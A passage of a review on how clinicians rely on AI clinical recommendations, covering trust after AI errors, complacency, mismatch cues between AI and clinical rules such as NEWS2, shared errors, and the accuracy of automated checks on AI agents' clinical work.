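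In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave 59 nurses and 9 physicians 21 written cases, each with an AI recommendation. After each case, participants learned whether the recommendation had been correct and won or lost points. The first four recommendations were correct and the next two were wrong. In total, 11 of the 21 were wrong.

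The 68 participants accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and about 84% of the correct ones, counting decisions that ran out of time as rejections. The feedback did not make them noticeably better at resisting wrong advice. Twenty-eight of them (41%) accepted the first wrong recommendation, and the group accepted 51% of the later ones. The later errors may have been more plausible, so this increase is not evidence that feedback did harm.

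In the same experiment, average trust fell from 5.38 to 3.56 on a seven-point scale when the first wrong recommendation appeared in one of the two sets of cases. Participants gave that rating before they learned that the recommendation was wrong, so they were probably reacting to its content rather than learning from an error. Over all 21 cases, trust declined in one set and stayed level in the other. Choudhury and colleagues could not say why the trends differed, because the sets had different cases and only one had a time limit.

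In Schlicker and colleagues' heart-sound experiment, the AI's accuracy fell from 90% to zero. The published procedure includes no feedback on individual answers, and participants' trust fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale. More worryingly, participants who classified each recording before seeing the AI's label became less confident in these first judgements, although their unaided accuracy did not decline. Their confidence also fell sooner than their trust in the AI. They had been told at the start that the AI was 96% accurate, which may have led them to blame themselves for the growing number of disagreements.

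In the last block, where every label was wrong, these participants got 52% of their answers right, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's label first. That block also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, so the results may reflect confusion about the display as well as the AI's errors. Everyone met the four accuracy levels in the same order, so fatigue is hard to rule out.

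An AI's early errors don't always have a lasting effect on how much physicians rely on it. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging* describes a study that varied the order in which physicians saw correct and incorrect diagnostic suggestions. The order did not affect whether they accepted the suggestions that followed.

Clinicians can learn from an AI's errors only if they find out about them. Suppose the doctor in the sepsis example overrides the "low risk" prediction and gives antibiotics, and the patient recovers. The recovery doesn't show whether the AI was wrong, because the patient might have recovered without the antibiotics.

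### When errors are rare

*Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* describes two ways people can fail when monitoring a system. They become worse at noticing infrequent signals the longer they watch. They can also become complacent, meaning they overestimate an automated system's competence and stop checking it properly. Complacency is the main concern when an AI's errors are rare.

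Direct evidence on how the AI's correctness rate changes reliance is mixed. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable. Even then, they detected fewer errors than people who did the task manually.

In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023), Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues tested 193 students and members of the public. For each of 120 simulated missions, participants chose between two unmanned vehicles with advice from a program that was 65% or 90% reliable. They knew roughly how reliable the program was and received feedback after every mission.

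Overall, participants with the more reliable program and those with the less reliable one did not differ significantly in how often they rejected wrong advice. Among participants whose display showed how the program had calculated its scores, those with the less reliable program rejected 76% of wrong advice and those with the more reliable one 65%. Reliability made no difference for participants with a simpler display. The display did not significantly change the effect of reliability, so the 11-point gap is weak evidence of complacency. Participants with the more reliable program also made correct decisions faster (14.3 seconds versus 17.2). They may have checked less, but the researchers did not track what they looked at.

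The effects of rare AI errors are easy to confuse with those of rare disease. Even without an AI, people who search images miss a larger share of targets when targets are uncommon. *The message matters* reports that this low-prevalence effect is one reason expert mammographers miss cancers. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that people labelling images missed fewer targets and raised more false alarms as targets became more common.

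An AI can have a high correctness rate even if it never finds the disease. If 6% of patients have cancer, software that labels every scan cancer-free misses every cancer but is still correct for 94% of patients.

In *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search*, Kunar, Montana and Watson (2024) had members of the public search 200 mammograms for cancer. In every group, 12 of the mammograms contained a cancer. Software drew red boxes around suspicious areas and correctly marked 33%, 67% or 83% of the cancers, depending on the group. Participants missed fewer cancers as this share rose.

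But in every group the software also drew false boxes on 47 of the 188 healthy images, so its overall correctness rate rose only from 72.5% to 75.5%. The experiment therefore varied how well the software found a rare disease but barely changed how often it was right overall. It also couldn't test complacency well, because the best version marked all but two cancers correctly.

Kunar and colleagues also told half of the groups with software what share of the cancers it would mark. This did not reduce missed cancers. It increased false alarms with the two less accurate versions of the software and did not affect them with the most accurate one.

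In screening, both disease and AI errors are rare. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports on a study in which radiologists coped well with an AI's false alarms. It warns that the risk of missing a cancer may be highest when the AI flags nothing, because the radiologist may then search the image less thoroughly. This could plausibly cause omission errors, but it doesn't establish that the risk grows as the AI's errors become rarer.

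### Experiments with too many errors

Researchers often set the AI's error rate far higher than a hospital would tolerate. In the mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes, 12 of the last 40 suggestions were wrong. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports on another breast-imaging study, in which the error rate was 30% and half of the cases were malignant.

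Researchers have a practical reason to use an AI with a high error rate, which is that it gives them more chances to see how people respond to wrong advice. If the AI is wrong 30% of the time, 1,000 decisions include 300 errors. At a 3% error rate, they include 30. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* describes an experiment in which the AI's accuracy was realistic, so participants had only two AI errors to catch at each level of time pressure. The results did not show that time pressure made people accept more errors, but with so few cases, a difference could easily go undetected.

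An experiment in which the AI makes many errors may overstate how often clinicians would reject correct advice from a more accurate AI and understate how often they would accept wrong advice from it. If an AI were correct in 97% of cases (p = 0.97) and clinicians accepted and overrode its advice at the rates in Choudhury and colleagues' experiment, they would respond appropriately in only about 83% of cases. That prediction is doubtful because it assumes that clinicians would keep rejecting one in six correct recommendations from a system that was almost never wrong. They would probably learn to accept more, but they might also check less and catch a smaller share of the errors.

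Wrong advice written by researchers may be easier or harder to spot than a real system's mistakes. Participants who see several obvious errors may start looking for planted ones, which a doctor on a ward has less reason to do. Ten correct suggestions at the start, as in Dratsch and colleagues' study, may build some trust but are a poor substitute for months of reliable service.

Patients may be safer with a more accurate AI even if clinicians catch a smaller share of its rarer errors. Suppose clinicians override half of the wrong advice from an AI that is correct 70% of the time, but only a fifth of the wrong advice from one that is correct 97% of the time. Out of 1,000 patients, they would accept wrong advice for 150 with the first AI and 24 with the second.

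### A simulation of errors in nursing

Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, tried to calculate how accurate an AI must be to keep errors below a chosen level. The model first predicts reliance, the probability that a nurse follows the AI, from the AI's accuracy (A), the nurse's experience and the complexity of the task. It then calculates

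error = reliance × (1 − A)

For a novice with a complex task, the AI needs an accuracy of about 0.89 to keep errors below 10% and 0.78 to keep them below 20%.

Both thresholds follow largely from the formula. Reliance can't exceed 1, so the error rate can't exceed 1 − A. A nurse who accepted all of the AI's advice would need an AI accuracy of 0.90 to meet the first target and 0.80 to meet the second. In the simulation, the required accuracies are only one or two percentage points lower.

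The formula also counts an error only when a nurse accepts wrong advice, so a nurse who ignored the AI completely would have an error rate of zero. Tajima predicts that, with an AI accuracy of 0.9, a novice will make errors in 9% of complex tasks and a nurse with ten years' experience in 5% of simple ones. In the equation, the novice follows the AI about 94% of the time and the experienced nurse about 54%. If overriding correct advice also counts as an error, the rates become about 15% for the novice and 47% for the experienced nurse, assuming that each task has two possible answers and that nurses follow correct and wrong advice equally often. The experienced nurse looks safer in the original results because the formula doesn't count the correct advice she rejects.

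Tajima estimated the effect of accuracy in the model from nine data points in three experiments, in which online workers, not nurses, predicted whether people at speed-dating events would want to meet again. Tajima set the effects of experience and complexity in advance, on theoretical grounds, so the finding that novices make more errors is an assumption of the model, not evidence about nurses.

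In Tajima's simulation, errors always fall as the AI becomes more accurate. As accuracy goes from 0.5 to 0.9, average reliance rises by only about 0.08, while wrong advice becomes one-fifth as common. Errors could increase with accuracy in a simulation like this if reliance rose fast enough. Tajima describes the model's thresholds as illustrative and calls for tests with nurses.

### Measuring change over repeated use

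Averaging results over a whole trial can hide changes in how clinicians use an AI. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour. They recommend measuring four effects at the same point in a trial.

In a hypothetical trial, clinicians who have never used the AI diagnose 70% of patients correctly at six months. Those using it for the first time get 78% right, those who have used it throughout get 74%, and those who have just lost it after six months of use get 66%.

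| Effect | Comparison | Result in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Global | AI throughout − never AI | 74 − 70 = +4 |
| Immediate | AI for the first time − never AI | 78 − 70 = +8 |
| Habituation | AI throughout − AI for the first time | 74 − 78 = −4 |
| Skilling | AI just removed − never AI | 66 − 70 = −4 |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. Here the AI still helps after six months, but repeated use has halved the benefit, and clinicians have become worse at working without it.

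Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" trial to estimate all four effects. Researchers randomly assign some clinicians to have the AI throughout and others never to have it. A third group gets it at staggered times, and a fourth starts with it and loses it at staggered times.

The usual alternatives are simpler but provide less information. Researchers can randomise clinicians to work with or without the AI for the whole trial, which often estimates the overall effect more efficiently but can't separate it into its parts. They can also randomise each case, as in the simulated primary care consultations, but a doctor who has come to depend on the AI may do worse when it is hidden in the next case, which would make the AI look more useful than it is.

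The proposed design spreads clinicians over more groups, so its estimates can be less precise. It also assumes that the AI stays the same throughout the trial and that clinicians don't influence one another's decisions, which may be unrealistic on a shared ward.

A negative habituation effect could mean that clinicians have started to accept more wrong advice or to ignore more correct advice. To find out which, researchers would need to record both rates over time, along with p. They would also need to compare AI systems with different correctness rates to learn whether rare errors had made clinicians less careful. Giving some doctors a worse AI to use with real patients would be hard to justify, so that comparison may have to come from simulations or from hospitals where the same system performs differently.

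## What a conflict between the AI and clinical rules reveals

The AI's correctness rate is an average over all patients, so it doesn't help a doctor decide which advice to doubt. A mismatch cue marks the patients for whom the AI and a clinical rule conflict. The cue is informative if the AI is wrong more often for these patients than for the others. The size of that difference depends on how accurate the AI and the rule are, and on how often both are wrong about the same patient.

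### How a system produces the cue

For the 68-year-old woman with a suspected chest infection, a hospital's software could produce a mismatch cue in five steps:

1. It runs the sepsis model on her record and gets an estimated risk, say 3%.
2. It converts the estimate into a category. If the hospital treats anything under 5% as low, the result is "low risk".
3. It applies the rule to her latest observations. Her NEWS2 score of 7 means "high risk".
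4. It compares the two categories.
5. It displays a flag because they differ.

The hospital chooses the cut-off in step 2. With a cut-off of 2%, her estimate would no longer count as low, and the flag might not appear. The comparison also makes sense only if both results measure the same thing. NEWS2 measures how ill a patient is, whatever the cause, so someone with heart failure can score 7 and still have a low risk of sepsis. NICE reduces this problem by applying its sepsis thresholds only to patients with a suspected infection.

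Rules can also test a recommended treatment. The AI Clinician, an experimental system, recommends doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for intensive-care patients with sepsis. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, defined four combinations of patient and dose as hazardous:

| Patient's condition | Hazardous dose |
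|---|---|
| Mean blood pressure below 55 mmHg | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour |
| Mean blood pressure above 95 mmHg | The maximum vasopressor dose |
| Mean blood pressure of 55 mmHg or less and low pressure in the central veins | No fluid |
| Normal blood pressure, high pressure in the central veins and over 10 litres of accumulated fluid | The maximum fluid dose |

The researchers used these rules to test and retrain the AI, but checking its recommendations against the rules could also give clinicians a cue at the bedside. At about 984,000 decision points from past patients, the AI's recommendation matched one of the hazards 20,079 times, and the doctors' treatment did so 21,489 times.

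Some of those matches were probably reasonable decisions. When blood pressure was below 55 mmHg, doctors gave little or no treatment 54% of the time. Festor and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have tolerated low pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well. There is also no agreed correct dose to compare with. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* points out that an AI meant to improve on current sepsis care will sometimes depart from usual practice, and clinicians must work out whether its unusual advice is better or harmful.

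### Partial conflicts, missing data and rules that don't apply

Many conflicts are less obvious than a score of 7 beside a "low risk" prediction. A score of 5 means moderate risk, so designers must decide whether it conflicts with that prediction. Clinicians will see many trivial warnings if designers flag every difference, but flagging only opposite extremes will miss some of the AI's errors.

Designers can also grade the flags. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports a study of red, yellow and green ratings in real clinics, although there the AI was checking the clinicians. Physician reviewers found diagnostic errors in 46% of red cases, 35% of yellow ones and 21% of green ones, so the colours were informative but imperfect. The reviewers agreed only weakly on what counted as an error, so these rates are approximate.

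The software needs a separate message for cases where missing data prevent it from applying the rule. Suppose nobody recorded the woman's breathing rate. Her other observations add up to 5 points, and breathing rate can add between 0 and 3, so her total must be between 5 and 8. Any total in that range means at least moderate risk, so the software can still report a conflict with the AI's "low risk". If her other observations added up to only 3, the total could be from 3 to 6, and the software should report that it can't apply the rule. Treating a missing measurement as normal would hide conflicts in the patients whom staff had examined least.

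*PatientFlowSynth* (2026), a test of AI agents that read patient records, has separate labels for insufficient and conflicting evidence. Two clinical reviewers checked 24 cases and agreed with all nine "insufficient" and all nine "conflicting" labels. But one reviewer chose "insufficient" for two cases in which the reference answer was that the record refuted the statement, so even people can find it hard to tell absent evidence from contrary evidence.

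A rule may also not apply to the patient. The Royal College of Physicians advises against using NEWS2 in pregnancy, and Festor and colleagues note that some patients with a brain injury need high blood pressure. The software therefore has to check a rule's exclusions before comparing the AI's advice with it. A pregnant patient's screen should state that NEWS2 doesn't apply, because a blank space could look like agreement.

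Guidelines also change, so an AI's answer can conflict with one version and follow another. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) used one language model to answer questions about heart disease and another to check each claim against European guidelines. Of 606 flagged claims, 37 followed a different version of the guideline from the one in the database.

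A gap in the rules can cause false alarms. In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents that wrote radiology documents for invented patients. Software checked each entry against a set of rules before saving it, and rejected any claim about the status of a report or task that no rule covered. That default caused 63 of the 125 unnecessary rejections.

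### What a flag does to the odds

Suppose a question has two possible answers, such as sepsis or no sepsis. An AI is right for 80 of 100 patients, and a rule is right for 75. Their errors are independent, so the rule is right 75% of the time whether or not the AI is right.

| | Rule right | Rule wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | 60 | 20 (flag) |
| **AI wrong** | 15 (flag) | 5 |

The flag appears for 35 patients, and the AI is wrong for 15 of them (43%). Among the other 65 patients, it is wrong for 5 (8%). An AI error is more than five times as likely when the flag appears, but the AI is still right for most flagged patients.

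With only two options, a clinician who overrode the AI on every flag would be following the rule for every patient. The clinician would be right about the same 75 patients as the rule, including 60 for whom the AI was also right and 15 for whom it was wrong.

Now suppose the clinician follows the AI when there is no flag and makes a fresh judgement when there is one. The clinician will be right about 60 of the unflagged patients. To beat the AI's total of 80, the clinician must also be right about more than 20 of the 35 flagged patients, or 57%. Being right about 70% of them would bring the overall figure to 84.5%. Beating the AI would take information beyond the two outputs, perhaps from examining the patient or ordering a test. Even perfect judgement on flagged patients would give only 95%, because the AI and the rule are both wrong about 5 patients, who therefore get no flag.

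If p is the AI's correctness rate and r is the rule's, the odds that the AI is wrong in a flagged case are

(1 − p)/p × r/(1 − r)

In the example, this is 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, or odds of 3 to 4, which is a probability of 43%. The next table keeps the rule's accuracy at 75% and varies the AI's accuracy.

| AI correctness rate | Cases flagged | AI wrong when flagged | AI wrong when not flagged | Clinician must be right in | Overall accuracy if the clinician is right in 70% of flagged cases |
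|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 25% | 4% | over 75% of flagged cases | 88.5% |
| 80% | 35% | 43% | 8% | over 57% | 84.5% |
| 60% | 45% | 67% | 18% | over 33% | 76.5% |

The same clinician improves on the two weaker AI systems but lowers the accuracy of the best one from 90% to 88.5%. As with the cautious interface in the earlier example, the results of a trial with a mediocre AI might therefore not hold for a better one.

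When a decision has only two options, whichever of the AI and the rule is more accurate overall is also right in most of their conflicts, even if their errors are related. They are equally accurate on the patients for whom they agree, so any difference in overall accuracy comes from the conflicts. A hospital deciding which to favour by default therefore needs to know which is more accurate on its own patients.

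For sepsis, it isn't obvious whether the AI or the clinical rule is more accurate. *NEWS, SIRS and qSOFA criteria for predicting sepsis* reports that the NEWS score had an AUROC of 0.74 in one database and 0.69 in another. Published AUROCs for the Epic Sepsis Model range from 0.62 to 0.92. These results come from different patients, so they don't show which would do better on a particular ward.

### The direction of the conflict

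The 43% is an average over two very different kinds of conflict. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients with a suspected infection have sepsis, and that the AI is correct for 80% of patients and the rule for 75%, whether or not the patients have sepsis.

| Rule | AI | Patients | Patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | High risk | 105 | 60 (57%) |
| High risk | Low risk (flag) | 195 | 15 (8%) |
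| Low risk | High risk (flag) | 155 | 20 (13%) |
| Low risk | Low risk | 545 | 5 (1%) |

When only the rule indicates high risk, the AI is wrong about 15 of 195 patients, or 8%. When only the AI indicates high risk, it is wrong about 135 of 155, or 87%. Across both kinds of conflict, it is wrong about 150 of 350, or 43%. A display with only the combined figure would make the AI's "low risk" predictions look much less reliable than they are and its "high risk" predictions much more reliable.

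On these invented numbers, the "low risk" prediction for the woman in the sepsis example is probably right. But her chance of sepsis is 8%, compared with 1% if the rule had also indicated low risk, and an 8% risk may well justify a blood test or even antibiotics. Overall accuracy counts a missed case of sepsis and an unnecessary course of antibiotics as equal errors, although few doctors would consider them equally bad.

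### Errors that the AI and the rule share

A mismatch cue can't appear when the AI and the rule make the same mistake. The next table varies how often both are wrong, while the AI stays correct for 80 of 100 patients and the rule for 75.

| | Independent errors | Some shared errors | All AI errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Flags | 35 | 25 | 5 |
| AI wrong when flagged | 15 of 35 (43%) | 10 of 25 (40%) | 0 of 5 |
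| AI wrong when not flagged | 5 of 65 (8%) | 10 of 75 (13%) | 20 of 95 (21%) |
| Best possible accuracy | 95% | 90% | 80% |

When the AI and the rule share some errors, the cue flags only half of the AI's mistakes, compared with three-quarters when their errors are independent. Clinicians might not notice, because the AI is wrong in about the same share of flagged cases (40% instead of 43%). The additional missed errors are among unflagged patients, where clinicians have the least reason to look. If the rule shares every AI error, the cue is misleading, because the AI is right in every flagged case.

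In practice, the AI and the clinical rules are likely to share some errors. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 independently written versions of a program through a million tests each. The versions failed together much more often than expected by chance. One explanation is that some inputs are harder for any program. Similarly, a learned model and a clinical rule can both be wrong about an unusual patient.

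The AI and the rule may also use the same data. If a nurse records the wrong breathing rate, both the NEWS2 score and the sepsis model's prediction could be wrong. Other information never reaches the record. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis* gives the example of fluid loss that can't be measured. Without this information, an AI could recommend more fluid for a patient who the clinician can see already has too much, and a rule that used the same chart would not help catch the mistake.

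Studies can easily overlook errors that the AI and clinicians share. *Deep learning algorithm in detecting intracranial hemorrhages on emergency computed tomographies* compared an AI with radiologists' reports on 4,946 head scans. The two disagreed on 162 scans, and a further reading found a brain bleed on 62 of these. The AI had missed 33 of the bleeds and the radiologists 29, so disagreement alone gave little indication of which side was wrong. The total count of bleeds combined these 62 with the 205 that both had found, but left out any that both had missed. If the AI and radiologists missed bleeds independently, both would have missed about five (33 × 29/205). The number would be higher if difficult scans misled both.

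Amoei and colleagues propose that before adopting an AI, hospitals measure how often it and clinicians are wrong on the same cases. Reviewers would establish the right answer for a sample of cases, then count how often the clinician was wrong, how often the AI was wrong, and how often both were. In their invented example, the clinician is wrong in 9.5% of cases and the AI in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases, but in the example both are wrong in 1.5%, about twice as many. Hospitals could do the same count for an AI and a clinical rule.

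An audit needs many cases to show that the AI and the clinical rules make errors independently. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting an AI unless the audit can show that shared errors are less than 1.2 times as common as chance would predict. With the error rates in their example, an AI and a set of rules whose errors were independent would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. Few hospitals could review that many, so it is safer to assume that a mismatch cue will miss more errors than it would if the errors were independent.

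### How accurate automated checks are

The calculations so far assume that software detects every conflict and never reports a false one. Several studies have measured how close real checks come to this, but not how clinicians respond to the flags.

In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) copied correct runs by AI agents in a simulated patient-record system and inserted one error into each copy, producing 416 faulty runs. A rule-based checker tested each run for problems such as a wrong dose or a missing laboratory test. Six language models also judged each run, given the agent's actions and the data from the patient's record.

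| Inserted error | Faulty runs | Rule checker detected | Majority of judges detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or low | 18 | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 30% | 100% |
| Laboratory result ignored | 60 | 100% | 85% |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 38 | 100% | 95% |
| Value misreported | 60 | 70% | 35% |
| Order reported but never placed | 60 | 100% | 90% |
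| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 60 | 0% | 100% |
| **All** | **416** | **71%** | **87%** |

Together, the checker and a majority of the judges detected 97% of the errors. If their misses had been unrelated, they would have detected about 96%, so the two methods complemented each other well. The errors that both missed were all misreported values. For every other type of error, at least one method caught every case. Adding more language models helped much less than combining the two methods, because the judges tended to miss the same errors.

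The 97% doesn't account for false flags. The correct runs in Ghafouri's experiment had all passed the rule checker already, so the experiment couldn't measure how often the checker wrongly flags correct runs. The individual judges wrongly flagged between 1% and 14% of them. False flags matter more when errors are rare. If 1% of runs were faulty, only 25% of the strongest judge's warnings would be right, and if 5% were faulty, 63% would be.

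False flags were common in the two studies that checked every flag. Masimov and colleagues found that only 284 of the 606 flagged claims about heart disease (47%) contradicted the guidelines. The checker had misjudged 235 correct claims, and most of the rest were right according to another source or guideline version. In the radiology study by Eminovic and colleagues, 71 of the 196 entries that the rules blocked (36%) would have caused an error. Adding a language-model checker raised the number of blocks to 595, of which 191 (32%) were justified.

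The rules were least often right to block the agent that made the fewest serious errors. Without the rules, Claude Sonnet 5.5 made a serious error in 7% of tasks, and only 4 of the 35 blocks on its work were justified. GLM-5.3 made a serious error in 27% of tasks, and 15 of the 25 blocks on its work were justified. The numbers are small, but they fit the calculation that flags on a more accurate AI are more often wrong.

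Checks also miss some errors. A blinded expert reviewed 100 claims that the heart-disease checker had accepted, and the results imply that 3.2% of all accepted claims were wrong. The checker had accepted 14,274 claims, so about 450 of them would be wrong, more than the 284 errors it had flagged. The true number could be anywhere from 95 to 963. A second language model helped to locate these errors. In the expert's sample, 3 of the 11 claims that the second model disputed were wrong, compared with 2 of the other 89.

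In the radiology study, serious errors fell from 19.4% of tasks to 16.7% with rules and 13.2% with both checks. Many of the remaining errors came from plausible but misleading statements in outside documents. A rule can confirm that a cited letter exists and belongs to the right patient, but not that the letter names the correct side of the body.

Written criteria also miss errors that nobody has foreseen. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into AI answers to medical questions and scored the altered answers against checklists that experts or language models had written. The errors often left the score unchanged. In one example, a dose a hundred times too high did not noticeably change the score. Adding criteria for known types of error improved detection, but also caused the checklists to flag some of the original answers.

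Language models need something to compare the advice with. In *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, Zhang and Beheshti (2026) gave 15 models pairs of clinical notes that differed in only one sentence, which was correct in one note and wrong in the other. The models saw each note separately. Random guessing would classify both notes correctly about 25% of the time, and 13 of the models did worse. One of the 13, Gemma 3 27B, wrongly flagged 79% of the correct notes. The same model wrongly flagged only 3% of correct runs in Ghafouri's experiment, where it could compare the agent's work with the patient's record. The tasks differed in other ways, and newer models may do better. But Ghafouri's judges also did badly when they saw only an agent's final answer, flagging 56% of correct runs and picking out the faulty ones no better than chance.

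Software that reliably finds conflicts may still be poor at finding errors that matter. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026) describes a program that compares a report with an image model's findings. In a test where half the reports were inconsistent, it flagged 97.7% of the inconsistent ones and 0.6% of the consistent ones. But a report can conflict with the image model and still be right. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, an AI's findings conflicted with the radiologist's report on 5,289 of 25,104 X-rays. A second radiologist found a clinically relevant missed finding in 47 of those cases, or 0.9%. Some flags appeared only because the first radiologist had used general wording, such as "known extensive disease". The second radiologist dismissed most of them within seconds, but so many false flags could cause alert fatigue in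 daily work.

A small test can make error checks look more reliable than they are. *DIASENTINEL* (2026), a diabetes screening system, has four rule-based checks that caught all 12 errors its developers planted and raised no false flags on 12 clean reports. Checks that wrongly flagged one clean report in ten would still have a 28% chance of raising no false flags on 12.

Acting on a mistaken flag can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. In the heart-disease study, the system automatically rewrote any claim the checker flagged. Of 75 distinct correct claims that the checker flagged, 15 were wrong after the rewrite.

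## What clinicians do when evidence contradicts the AI

Even if a mismatch cue identifies the patients for whom an AI is most likely to be wrong, it may not help, because clinicians may ignore it or react to it in the wrong cases. Only one experiment appears to have tested how such a cue affects health professionals' decisions. Other studies offer indirect evidence, either because nobody pointed out the contradiction or because the participants weren't clinicians.

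### A direct test in stroke rehabilitation

After a stroke, therapists assess how well a patient can move an affected arm. In *RuleEdit*, Lee and Teo asked 21 people to make this assessment from videos of stroke survivors raising a hand to the mouth, as if drinking. Nine were occupational therapists or physiotherapists with experience of stroke rehabilitation. The other 12 were health workers with little such experience and students of medicine, nursing or physiotherapy. Participants used a three-level scale that covered how fully the hand reached the mouth and whether the patient compensated by leaning or lifting a shoulder.

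A neural network also graded each video. Participants saw its grade, a confidence score and the three measurements that had most influenced that grade. In one condition they also saw a table of three rules, each of which used two thresholds to turn a single measurement of the patient's movement into a grade. The table highlighted any conflict with the network's grade.

Everyone first graded 14 videos unaided. They then made 14 decisions with the mismatch cue and 14 without it, in an order that varied between participants. In each condition, the AI was right about 10 of the 14 videos (71%).

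| | Without cue | With cue |
|---|---|---|
| First judgement right | 67.7% | 67.9% |
| Final judgement right | 69.7% | 82.0% |
| Correct advice accepted | 88.1% | 95.2% |
| Wrong advice overridden | 41.6% | 62.1% |
| Changed from wrong to right (share of all decisions) | 14.7% | 18.9% |
| Changed from right to wrong (share of all decisions) | 12.7% | 4.7% |

Without the cue, the AI barely helped, because participants changed almost as many right answers to wrong ones as they corrected. With the cue, their final accuracy was 12 percentage points higher, mostly because they changed fewer right answers to wrong ones. That drop was statistically significant. They also corrected more wrong answers, but this increase was smaller and could be due to chance.

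Judging by the acceptance rates, participants were much better at telling correct advice from wrong advice with the cue (discrimination d′ = 1.98) than without it (d′ = 0.97), but about equally willing to accept advice in general (response bias c = −0.68 with the cue and −0.70 without). Their first judgements were equally accurate in both conditions, so a difference in their own skill can't explain the improvement.

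According to the published rates, when Lee and Teo's participants disagreed with the AI, those who had been right switched to its wrong answer about 54% of the time without the cue and 27% with it. Those who had been wrong switched to its correct answer 74% of the time without the cue and 84% with it. In the seven clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues compared, clinicians abandoned right answers in 9% to 36% of the cases where the AI was wrong. Lee and Teo's participants were misled more often than these clinicians, so the cue had more opportunity to help.

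### How far the stroke result can be trusted

The experiment had 21 participants, who each faced four AI errors per condition, so only 84 decisions in each condition involved wrong advice. The cue accounts for about 17 extra overrides. For the nine experienced therapists, the difference was about 5 decisions out of 36, which could easily be chance. Their clearest gain was in accepting correct advice, which rose from 86% to 99%. The study is therefore weak evidence that a mismatch cue helps experienced clinicians catch an AI's errors.

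There are two more reasons to be cautious about the paper's results. Lee and Teo report different significance levels for the rise in overrides of wrong advice and the fall in its acceptance, although the two changes are equivalent. They also describe only one set of 14 videos, so participants may have graded the same videos with and without the cue. If so, those who had the cue first could have remembered what it revealed, which would make its effect look smaller than it was.

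The rules were also accurate, scoring 91% in Lee and Teo's validation tests compared with about 82% for the neural network, although the two scores may not be strictly comparable. Participants could therefore have improved by copying the rules whenever they saw a conflict, without looking at the video again. Those who overrode wrong advice seem to have reached the right grade about 75% of the time with the cue and about 60% without it. Copying could explain this difference, but so could a more careful second look. A hospital whose rule is less accurate than its AI might see a smaller benefit or none.

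These rules also differed from a clinical guideline. Lee and Teo's software learned the thresholds from the same collection of videos that it used to train the network, and the researchers kept the three rules that performed best. The rules resemble a second, simpler AI whose workings anyone can read. They identified the network's errors better than the network's own confidence scores did. A score such as NEWS2, which experts fixed in advance for a different purpose, might not do as well.

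Designers have proposed similar displays for other fields without testing them on clinicians. *NSIDDx* (2026) describes a diagnostic system for clinics with few resources that would show a language model's output beside that of a rule-based program whenever the two disagreed. In its worked example, a patient with the inflammatory disease sarcoidosis, they disagreed because the software had extracted the patient's information incorrectly, so a conflict can reveal a fault in the data as well as a wrong diagnosis. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* proposes a warning when a system is confident but its explanations are inconsistent. It gives an invented scenario in which a clinician sees this warning beside a diagnosis of melanoma and examines the mole again.

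### Contradictory outcomes without a cue

Without a cue, clinicians have to notice for themselves when the evidence conflicts with the AI. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians could do this by watching how patients responded to treatment. They recruited physicians online and analysed responses from 223, with 105 in one experiment and 118 in another.

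Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease and decided whether to give each one an unproven drug. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. After each decision, the physician learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were wrong, because the drug had the same effect in both groups. It worked in the first experiment but not in the second.

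| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who recover with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Patients who recover without it | 20% | 70% |
| "High sensitivity" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness for "high sensitivity" patients (0–100) | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness for "low sensitivity" patients (0–100) | 51.0 | 47.2 |
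| True effectiveness for both groups | 50 | 0 |

In both experiments, physicians treated more of the patients with the "high sensitivity" label and thought the drug worked better for them. In the second experiment, they rated a useless drug about halfway up the scale even for patients the AI labelled as less sensitive.

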